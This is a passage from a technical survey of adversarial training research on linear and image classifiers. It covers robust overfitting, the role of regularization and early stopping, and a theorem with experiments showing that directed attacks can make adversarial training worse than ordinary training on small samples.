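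Unlike the ridge theorem, Theorem 4.1 does not lead to a formula showing that a small penalty always helps. Donhauser and colleagues instead solved its equations numerically for $\epsilon = 0.05$ and compared $\lambda = 1$ with the limit $\lambda \to 0$. The regularized classifier had the lower robust error, and simulations with 1,000 examples followed the predicted curves. Their abstract says that they prove the benefit of regularization for both regression and classification, but for classification they prove only the formulas for the errors. They found the benefit by evaluating these formulas at particular values, and the calculation was numerically unstable for small $\gamma$.

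### The average margin and the smallest margin

Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the penalty helps because it makes the weights sparser, meaning fewer differ appreciably from zero. Dense weights make a classifier very vulnerable to this kind of attack. If a vector of length 1 spreads its weight evenly over 8,000 coordinates, its absolute weights add up to about 89. An attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ can then shift the output by 8.9, while the output normally has a standard deviation of 1.

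A strong penalty keeps $\theta$ short, and for small margins the logistic loss is nearly a straight line. Every example then counts equally, so training maximizes the average margin after the attack. Under consistent perturbations, this average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\langle\theta, x_i\rangle - \epsilon\|\Pi_\perp\theta\|_1.$$

Putting weight on an irrelevant coordinate helps only if that coordinate's average product with the label exceeds $\epsilon$ in absolute value. With 1,000 examples, these averages vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.032, so only about 13 of the 7,999 irrelevant coordinates would have averages above 0.1 in absolute value. The rest would get a weight of exactly zero. The count of 13 follows from Donhauser and colleagues' approximation, but they do not give it. The first coordinate dominates because its average is about 0.80.

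The true classifier does poorly by the smallest margin, the criterion that training approaches as $\lambda \to 0$. Its average margin is about 0.80, but among 1,000 examples, the one closest to the boundary typically has a margin of around 0.001. A classifier can raise that margin by adding a little of the example to $\theta$. This hardly affects the other examples, because random inputs in high dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. But it puts weight on thousands of irrelevant coordinates, and the robust max-margin classifier has to do something like this for many examples.

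In the simulations, reducing $\lambda$ raised the smallest margin, lowered the average margin and made the weights denser, and the density of the weights closely tracked the robust error. This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it. The result also depends on a sparse $\theta^\star$, which Donhauser and colleagues chose because $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training favours sparse solutions. Their ridge theorem holds equally for sparse and dense truths.

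Their appendix reports two cases in which the benefit disappears. When they trained against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, even the best ridge penalty made almost no difference. Such an attack lowers every margin by $\epsilon\|\theta\|$, which is the same for all weight vectors of a given length. The robust max-margin direction is therefore identical to the ordinary one, and the training loss does not favor sparse weights. They also found no overfitting with ordinary training, in either standard or robust error. The result for robust error is uninformative because that error was already at its maximum whenever $d$ exceeded $n$.

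In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) derived exact high-dimensional formulas for several kinds of attack and penalty. They found that when data are scarce, the choice of penalty norm matters more as the perturbations grow.

### Checking that noise is not responsible

Adversarial training can introduce label noise. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, about 8% of the training inputs have a first coordinate within 0.1 of zero. The training adversary can push these inputs across the true boundary without changing their labels, which makes the labels wrong. To rule out this noise as the explanation, Donhauser and colleagues repeated the training using only consistent perturbations, which don't cross the true boundary. The robust errors were similar, and training with a positive penalty still gave a lower robust error than the robust max-margin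 classifier. Theorem 4.1 gives the same limits for both kinds of training, because the effect of an attack on the first coordinate alone vanishes as $d$ grows.

The match does not hold for large attacks. In simulations with 500 parameters and no penalty, strong inconsistent perturbations gave a lower robust error than consistent ones. The inconsistent perturbations created so much effective noise that the training loss could no longer approach zero, which acted as accidental regularization.

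Donhauser and colleagues produced the same effect by flipping some of the training labels, with $d = 8{,}000$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. With few flipped labels, the data remained robustly separable and training ended at the robust max-margin classifier. With enough flipped labels, no classifier could interpolate the attacked data, so the training loss rose and the robust error fell. Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend flipping labels, and a classifier with a well-chosen ridge penalty had a lower robust error at every noise level.

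### The evidence for early stopping

Earlier work had shown that stopping gradient descent early in linear regression corresponds to choosing a positive ridge penalty, so the ridge theorem also supports early stopping. For logistic regression, Donhauser and colleagues presented only simulations in the 2021 paper and left a proof to future work. They ran 500,000 steps of gradient descent without a penalty, with $d/n = 8$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Stopping early gave much lower standard and robust errors than continuing towards the robust max-margin classifier.

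Their only experiment with neural networks used images of the handwritten digits 1 and 3 from the standard MNIST dataset. To remove mislabelled or ambiguous images, they trained networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units on the full training data and discarded every image that at least one network took more than 100 epochs to fit. They then trained networks of these widths on 2,000 of the remaining images and measured robust accuracy with a ten-step attack on each test image. Robust accuracy was significantly higher at its peak during training than at the end.

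This experiment shows that the effect also occurs in neural networks, but the evidence is limited. The networks are tiny, there are only two classes, and Donhauser and colleagues call the images only "arguably" free of noise. The best accuracy during a training run is also always at least as high as the final accuracy, so only the size of the gap between them counts as evidence.

Several later papers prove parts of what the simulations suggest. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, show that on robustly separable data, gradient descent for $\ell_\infty$-adversarial logistic regression converges to the robust max-margin direction at any constant step size. Convergence is extremely slow. In a two-example problem they analyse exactly, the distance from that direction after $t$ steps approaches $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which is still about 0.2 after 500,000 steps,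 or an angle of about 11 degrees.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared early stopping with interpolation in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. For a broad class of problems with noisy labels, they proved that early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples to come close to the lowest possible standard error, while every interpolating classifier needs at least exponentially many. They also proved that for convex and smooth losses, early-stopped and ridge-regularized solutions differ in direction by at most 45 degrees. These results concern ordinary training and standard risk. The 45-degree bound does not carry over directly to $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, because the adversarial loss contains $\|\theta\|_1$ and so is not smooth.

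Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study robust risk in regression rather than classification. Their networks are so wide that training behaves like a linear method with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). With early stopping, ordinary training of these networks reduces the robust risk at the best possible rate. If training continues to a perfect fit of noisy labels, the robust risk grows at least as fast as $\log(nr^d)$, where $r$ is the size of the attack and $nr^d$ tends to infinity. In their experiments, which included real data on diabetes patients, the robust risk fell and then rose during training. For adversarial training of very wide networks, they cite a 2025 proof by Fu and Wang that prolonged training eventually reduces robustness.

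None of these theorems covers the case that Donhauser and colleagues left open, adversarially trained logistic regression with noiseless labels. Theorem 4.1 and the convergence proof by Feng and Paudice describe where training ends and how robust the final classifier is. A proof for the open case would also need to describe the robust error at intermediate steps.

### Mislabelled images and hard images

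Sanyal and colleagues offer a different explanation of why early stopping helps. They prove that if small single-class regions contain a large share of the data, and each region has at least one mislabelled training example, any classifier that fits all the labels is vulnerable throughout those regions. Networks take longer to fit mislabelled examples than correct ones, so stopping early avoids fitting the wrong labels. In one experiment, a network had learned the correctly labelled data by iteration 20 but fitted the wrong labels only later, and by iteration 160 an adversary could fool it far more often.

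Adversarial training only partly prevents a network from fitting wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST and trained one network normally and another adversarially. The normally trained network fitted every label, while the adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which were mislabelled. They take this as evidence that robust training does not fit noise, but the adversarially trained network must have fitted most of the wrong labels, since about 8,100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images would have been mislabelled.

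Dong, Liu and Shang argued in 2021 that removing problematic examples can largely prevent robust overfitting. Donhauser and colleagues cite this claim and report that a gap remained after they cleaned MNIST. The two positions are compatible, since the linear results show that robust overfitting can occur without noise but do not measure how much of it noise causes in a large image classifier.

Two recent studies of deep networks trace much of the problem to images that are hard rather than necessarily mislabelled. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. Adversarially trained networks reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images if these were in the training set, and about 0% if they were not. Robust test accuracy began to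 fall at the point in training when the networks began to fit the hard images. Removing images before training had the following effect:

| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

A network trained on a fifth less data was thus more robust, though less accurate on unaltered images. When Lee and colleagues replaced the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones, robust accuracy hardly changed, so the correct labels had contributed almost nothing to robustness. The gain from removing hard images was smaller for smaller attacks, and robust accuracy fell again when they removed more than about 20% of the data. They therefore prefer to keep the hard images and train the network to be less certain about them.

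Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, give a reason to doubt that bad labels are the main problem. They trained 60 models of each of several architectures, using six methods, and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified at their most robust point. There were 8,979 such images for the small network MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10. A larger network can learn many of these images robustly, so most of their labels are presumably right. In Lee and Chung's theoretical model, all the labels are correct, but the network cannot represent the robust feature that identifies some of the examples. It fits those examples by memorizing random patterns in the inputs, and these patterns eventually overwhelm what it has learned from the other examples.

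Lee and Chung also tested adversarial distillation, in which a network learns from the predictions of an already robust "teacher" network. Teachers that were uncertain about the unlearnable images suppressed robust overfitting, while confident ones could make it worse, even if they were more robust. Like the label smoothing that Lee and colleagues recommend, distillation from an uncertain teacher removes the pressure to fit every training example completely, as a ridge penalty does in a linear model.

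### Robust overfitting in 2025 and 2026

Robust overfitting is still normal in standard adversarial training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports it on CIFAR-10 for attack sizes between 2/255 and 8/255, and larger attacks cause more of it. It also occurs in larger networks, as Rice and colleagues had already found.

More data clearly improves robustness. Training on large numbers of synthetic images from diffusion models, a type of image generator, is arguably the most effective approach so far, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026). This improvement alone doesn't show that robust overfitting goes away, since extra data could raise robust accuracy throughout training without preventing a decline at the end. The experiment by Lee and colleagues also suggests that the kind of data matters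 as well as the amount.

Other methods make the choice of stopping point less important. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025), where "interpolation" means blending network parameters rather than fitting data perfectly, reports a minimal gap between the best and final robust accuracy on three data sets. Data augmentation and methods that favour flat regions of the training loss also reduce this gap.

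A perfect fit does not always harm an adversarially trained network. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer vision transformer, a type of image network, can drive its robust training loss towards zero and still have a small robust test error. The guarantee holds only if the signal is strong enough compared with the noise in the inputs and the attack is small enough.

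## When adversarial training does worse than ordinary training

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) reported that it raised the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its standard accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Someone who needs a robust model might well accept that loss. But Clarysse and colleagues found conditions in which adversarial training raises the robust error as well as the standard error.

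### Why robustness can cost accuracy

The first explanations held that accuracy and robustness conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that a trade-off exists in a simple model, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a training method, TRADES, for balancing the two. In these models, as Raghunathan and colleagues pointed out, the adversary can change the answer that the best possible classifier would give, so no classifier can be best at both tasks even with unlimited data. That is a poor description of a photograph that people still recognize easily after the attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the classes in real image data sets are separated, and concluded that one classifier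 could be both accurate and robust. (This is Yao-Yuan Yang, not Fanny Yang.)

Raghunathan, Fanny Yang and colleagues blamed a shortage of data instead. In their example, the true function is a staircase. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, the label is the input plus a little noise, and the adversary can move an input slightly to either side without changing its label. A straight line fits the whole numbers well, and ordinary training finds it from a few examples. Adversarial training also has to fit a flat step around each example, which requires a more complicated function that predicts badly between the examples. Once the training set covered every whole number, adversarial training gave the lower error. It also did better at every sample size when the true function was flat, because a simple function was then robust too.

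*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, showed that this harm can appear in linear regression without any noise. Suppose the true parameters are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the only training input is $(0, 0, 1)$, with label 1. The min-norm interpolator is $(0, 0, 1)$. Adding the altered input $(1, 1, 0)$, whose true label is also 1, changes the min-norm interpolator to $(1/2, 1/2, 1)$, which is closer to the truth in the first parameter and further from it in the second. If the first measurement has variance 1 and the second has variance 4, the standard risk rises from 1 to 1.25, even though the added example is labeled correctly.

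The harm depends on the unequal variances. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that when inputs vary equally in every direction, fitting extra consistent examples never raises the standard risk of the min-norm interpolator. They also proved that robust self-training removes the trade-off in noiseless linear regression. In this method, an ordinary model labels extra unlabelled inputs, and the robust model must match those labels while also resisting the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training lowered both standard and robust error compared with plain adversarial training at every sample size they tried.

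*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, under some conditions, adversarial training leaves the standard error above its best possible value by a fixed amount even with unlimited data. In that setting, the most accurate direction differs from the most robust one, whereas the two are the same in the model that Clarysse and colleagues study.

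### The theorem on directed attacks

In the linear model of Clarysse and colleagues, only the first coordinate, which is $r/2$ or $-r/2$, carries information about the class. The other $d - 1$ coordinates are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A directed attack shifts the first coordinate by at most $\epsilon_{tr}$ during training and $\epsilon_{te}$ during testing, both below $r/2$.

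The theorem assumes that $n$ is smaller than $d - 1$. The noise coordinates can then separate the training examples perfectly by themselves, even though they are useless for fresh inputs. Let $\kappa$ be the largest margin that a weight vector of length 1 can achieve on the noise coordinates alone, and let $\tilde\theta$ be the vector that achieves it. The robust max-margin classifier, to which adversarial training converges, divides its weight between the signal and this noise direction. If it puts weight $a$ on the signal and $b$ on $\tilde\theta$, with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, its smallest margin under the training attack is

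$$a\left(\frac{r}{2} - \epsilon_{tr}\right) + b\kappa.$$

This is largest when $a$ and $b$ are in the same proportion as the two quantities they multiply, so

$$\hat\theta \propto \left(\frac{r}{2} - \epsilon_{tr},\; \kappa\tilde\theta\right).$$

A larger training budget shrinks the first entry and does not change the others. The attack moves all the training points towards the true boundary, so the classifier relies more on noise to make up for the lost distance.

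On a fresh input, the noise coordinates add a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\kappa$ to the unnormalized output, while the test attack leaves only $r/2 - \epsilon_{te}$ of the signal. The robust error is therefore

$$\text{Err}(\hat\theta; \epsilon_{te}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{(r/2 - \epsilon_{tr})(r/2 - \epsilon_{te})}{\sigma\kappa}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The first part of Theorem 3.1 follows directly. With probability 1, the robust error strictly increases with the training budget, whatever the test budget. Setting $\epsilon_{te} = 0$ shows that the standard error increases too. Developers normally train against the attack they expect to face, but here the best training budget is zero.

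The second part shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the ratio $\kappa/\sigma$ differs from $\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$ by at most $1 + \sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)/n}$. Clarysse and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the damage done by adversarial training.

Clarysse and colleagues extend the theorem to attacks that don't depend on knowing where the signal is. These attacks are small perturbations whose absolute changes sum to at most $\epsilon$. They do the most damage by changing only the coordinate with the largest weight, which is the signal coordinate if the classes are far enough apart.

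### A worked example

One of their simulations uses $r = 12$, $\sigma = 1$, $d = 1{,}000$, $n = 50$ and a test budget of 4. The figures below are calculated from the formula above, with $\kappa$ set to $\sqrt{999/50} \approx 4.47$; Clarysse and colleagues do not print them.

Ordinary training weights the signal and the noise direction in the ratio 6 to 4.47. The test attack reduces the signal from 6 to 2, so the robust error is $\Phi(-6 \times 2/4.47) = \Phi(-2.68)$, or about 0.4%. Adversarial training with a budget of 4 changes the ratio to 2 to 4.47, which raises the robust error to $\Phi(-2 \times 2/4.47) = \Phi(-0.89)$, or about 18.5%. These figures use $\kappa = 4.47$, but $\kappa$ varies from sample to sample. The theorem bounds it between 3.09 and 5.85 with 95% probability, so the robust error is between 10% and 25% after adversarial training and at most 2% after ordinary training.

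The gap between the two methods is largest at intermediate sample sizes. With the same $r$ and budgets, it is 18 percentage points at $d/n = 20$ and peaks at about 24 points near $d/n = 58$. It falls to 10 points at $d/n = 1{,}000$, because ordinary training also learns little of the signal there and has a robust error of 35%.

In this model, more data eventually closes the gap but never makes adversarial training better than ordinary training. Once there are too many examples for the noise coordinates to separate, both max-margin classifiers put all their weight on the signal and make no errors. The finding that adversarial training helps when data are plentiful comes from the image experiments.

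### Standard error and susceptibility

To explain the increase in robust error, Clarysse and colleagues split it into two parts. An attacked input counts as an error only if the classifier was already wrong about it or the attack changes the prediction. The share of inputs whose prediction an attack can change is the classifier's susceptibility, so

$$\text{robust error} \le \text{standard error} + \text{susceptibility}.$$

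The two sides can differ because susceptibility includes wrong predictions that an attack could make right. Zhang and colleagues used an exact version, in which the second term counts only correctly classified inputs that the adversary can push across the boundary. Susceptibility ignores the true label, so it is a cleaner measure of the goal of adversarial training, which is to get the same prediction for every permitted version of an input.

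Their main explanation is that adversarial training reduces susceptibility slightly but raises the standard error by more. The linear formula gives this pattern only in some settings. The figures below, again calculated with $\kappa = 4.47$, compare the example above with a second setting from their appendix, where the classes are closer together.

| Setting | Training | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
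|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 12$, attack of 4 | Ordinary | below 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $r = 12$, attack of 4 | Adversarial | 0.4% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| $r = 6$, attack of 2.5 | Ordinary | 2.2% | 36.8% | 36.9% |
| $r = 6$, attack of 2.5 | Adversarial | 36.9% | 20.8% | 47.8% |

With $r = 6$, adversarial training makes predictions more stable, but the classifier gets worse because so many of the stable predictions are wrong. A classifier that ignored the signal would be immune to this attack but right only half the time. With $r = 12$, the standard error hardly changes, but susceptibility rises sharply. Ordinary training had produced a classifier close to the true rule, and adversarial training puts extra weight on noise, which brings many inputs within reach of the attack. According to the appendix, which describes both effects, the fall in susceptibility dominates when samples are small. But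 the first two rows show that this also depends on the strength of the signal.

### Experiments on images

Clarysse and colleagues used the linear analysis to choose attacks on images. Their main data set was a version of Waterbirds, which they built by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto unrelated backgrounds. The network has to tell water birds from land birds. One attack brightens or darkens the bird by up to 0.3, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Another adds motion blur to the bird, using a filter up to 15 pixels wide. Neither attack changes the background.

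On CIFAR-10, the adversary blacks out a 2×2 square of the image. On near-infrared photographs of hands, where the task is to distinguish a pointing index finger from an L shape, it blacks out a larger square.

| Data and attack | Model | Adversarial training hurts | Adversarial training helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, lighting | ResNet50, pretrained on ImageNet | 20 images | Larger samples |
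| Waterbirds, motion blur | ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet | 20 images, slightly | 50 images |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 mask | ResNet18 | 500 images | Larger samples |
| Hand gestures, square mask | Logistic regression | 300 images | No larger sample reported |

In the Waterbirds experiments with 20 images, susceptibility fell slightly as the training budget grew, but the standard error rose by more. Adversarial training also hurt two other pretrained networks, VGG19 and DenseNet121, on small samples and helped them on large ones.

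The CIFAR-10 experiment also varied how thorough the training attack was. Checking every mask position at each training step would take too long, so the attack tried only the most promising ones. With 500 images, trying more positions lowered susceptibility but raised the standard error further, and the robust error rose. Earlier work on "catastrophic overfitting" had found the reverse for other attacks, where networks trained against weak attacks failed against stronger ones in testing.

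The hand-gesture experiment is the closest to the theorem, because the model is linear and fits 300 images using 40,000 pixels. The training photographs came from ten people and the test photographs from ten others. Robust error rose with the size of the training mask. Since each pixel has one weight, Clarysse and colleagues could display the weights as an image and see that adversarial training had increased the weights on the background.

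Robust overfitting seems to explain only part of the Waterbirds result. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly, so Clarysse and colleagues tried early stopping, based on held-out images, for the lighting attack with 20 images. This narrowed the gap between adversarial and ordinary training, but the average robust errors were still 33.5% and 29.1%, respectively. They had also tuned the learning rate and weight decay for low robust error on held-out data, so poor settings are an unlikely cause.

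The effect disappeared with the usual small perturbations spread over the whole image. Adversarial training on Waterbirds raised the standard error but lowered the robust error, even on small samples, when perturbations were limited to a Euclidean ($\ell_2$) length of 0.2 or to 2/255 per pixel ($\ell_\infty$). The $\ell_\infty$ comparison is a weak test because the ordinarily trained networks misclassified every attacked image, so adversarial training could not have done worse. The $\ell_2$ comparison is more informative because ordinary training kept some robust accuracy.

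### How far the experiments reach

Twenty photographs is a very small training set, but Clarysse and colleagues answer that ordinary training on it brought the standard error below 10%, so the networks had learned the task. They could do so because they had been pretrained on ImageNet and were only fine-tuned on the 20 images. Someone with 20 labelled photographs would probably do the same, so the experiment is realistic in this respect. But pretraining makes the comparison with the theorem looser, because the theorem's classifier starts with no knowledge. The VGG19 and DenseNet121 experiments have the same limitation, since both networks were pretrained. The hand-gesture classifier is better evidence here because it was not pretrained.

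The range of sample sizes in which adversarial training does harm may also be narrow. For motion blur, adversarial training did slightly worse than ordinary training with 20 images, but better with 50.

Clarysse and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the attacks to fit the theory. The experiments still provide some test of it, because the theory had to predict which attacks would make adversarial training do worse than ordinary training, and the $\ell_2$ attack had the opposite effect, as expected. Bad lighting and motion blur are also ordinary problems in photography. The experiments show that adversarial training can do worse, but they give little idea of how often it does.

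Clarysse and colleagues offer two practical conjectures that they did not test. They suspect that with few training examples it is better not to train on attacks that remove much of the class information, even when the model will face those attacks later. They also doubt that existing remedies for the trade-off, including robust self-training, would work against directed attacks, because these attacks weaken every feature useful for the task.

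### Later work on attacks along the signal

Fanny Yang's group examined the direction of the attack again in a study of certified training, which minimizes a provable upper bound on the loss under attack. Ordinary adversarial training only minimizes the loss for the worst perturbation it finds. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) let the adversary move inputs along $k$ random directions at right angles to each other. As $k$ grows, one of these directions is more likely to point roughly towards the decision boundary, while the size of the attack stays the same.

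On artificial data with 500 points in ten dimensions, certified training had higher robust error than adversarial training, and the gap grew with $k$, reaching 45 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 the gap reached about 5 points. Data were not scarce in these experiments, so attacks along the signal can hurt certified training even outside the small-sample regime.

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, studied linear classifiers with plentiful data and found the same division between directions. When the attack was mostly at right angles to the true parameter vector, sufficiently strong adversarial training neutralized it without reducing accuracy. When the attack was along that vector, defending against it reduced accuracy, and a single training strength gave the lowest robust error. They conclude that developers need to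 find this strength by cross-validation. The best strength is zero in the small-sample model of Clarysse and colleagues, so the search should include ordinary training. With only 20 labelled images, though, few can be held out to compare strengths.

Research from 2025 and 2026 bears on the result less directly. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) analyses attacks that preserve the true label but are not confined to the signal, and describes benefits of robust training against them. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that adversarial training on ImageNet improved adversarial robustness by about 25% but worsened robustness to common image corruptions by about 23%. Those networks had not trained on the corruptions, whereas Clarysse and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of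 attack. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) still describes adversarial training as one of the most effective defences. It analyses $\ell_2$ perturbations, and adversarial training helped against this kind of perturbation on Waterbirds even with few images.
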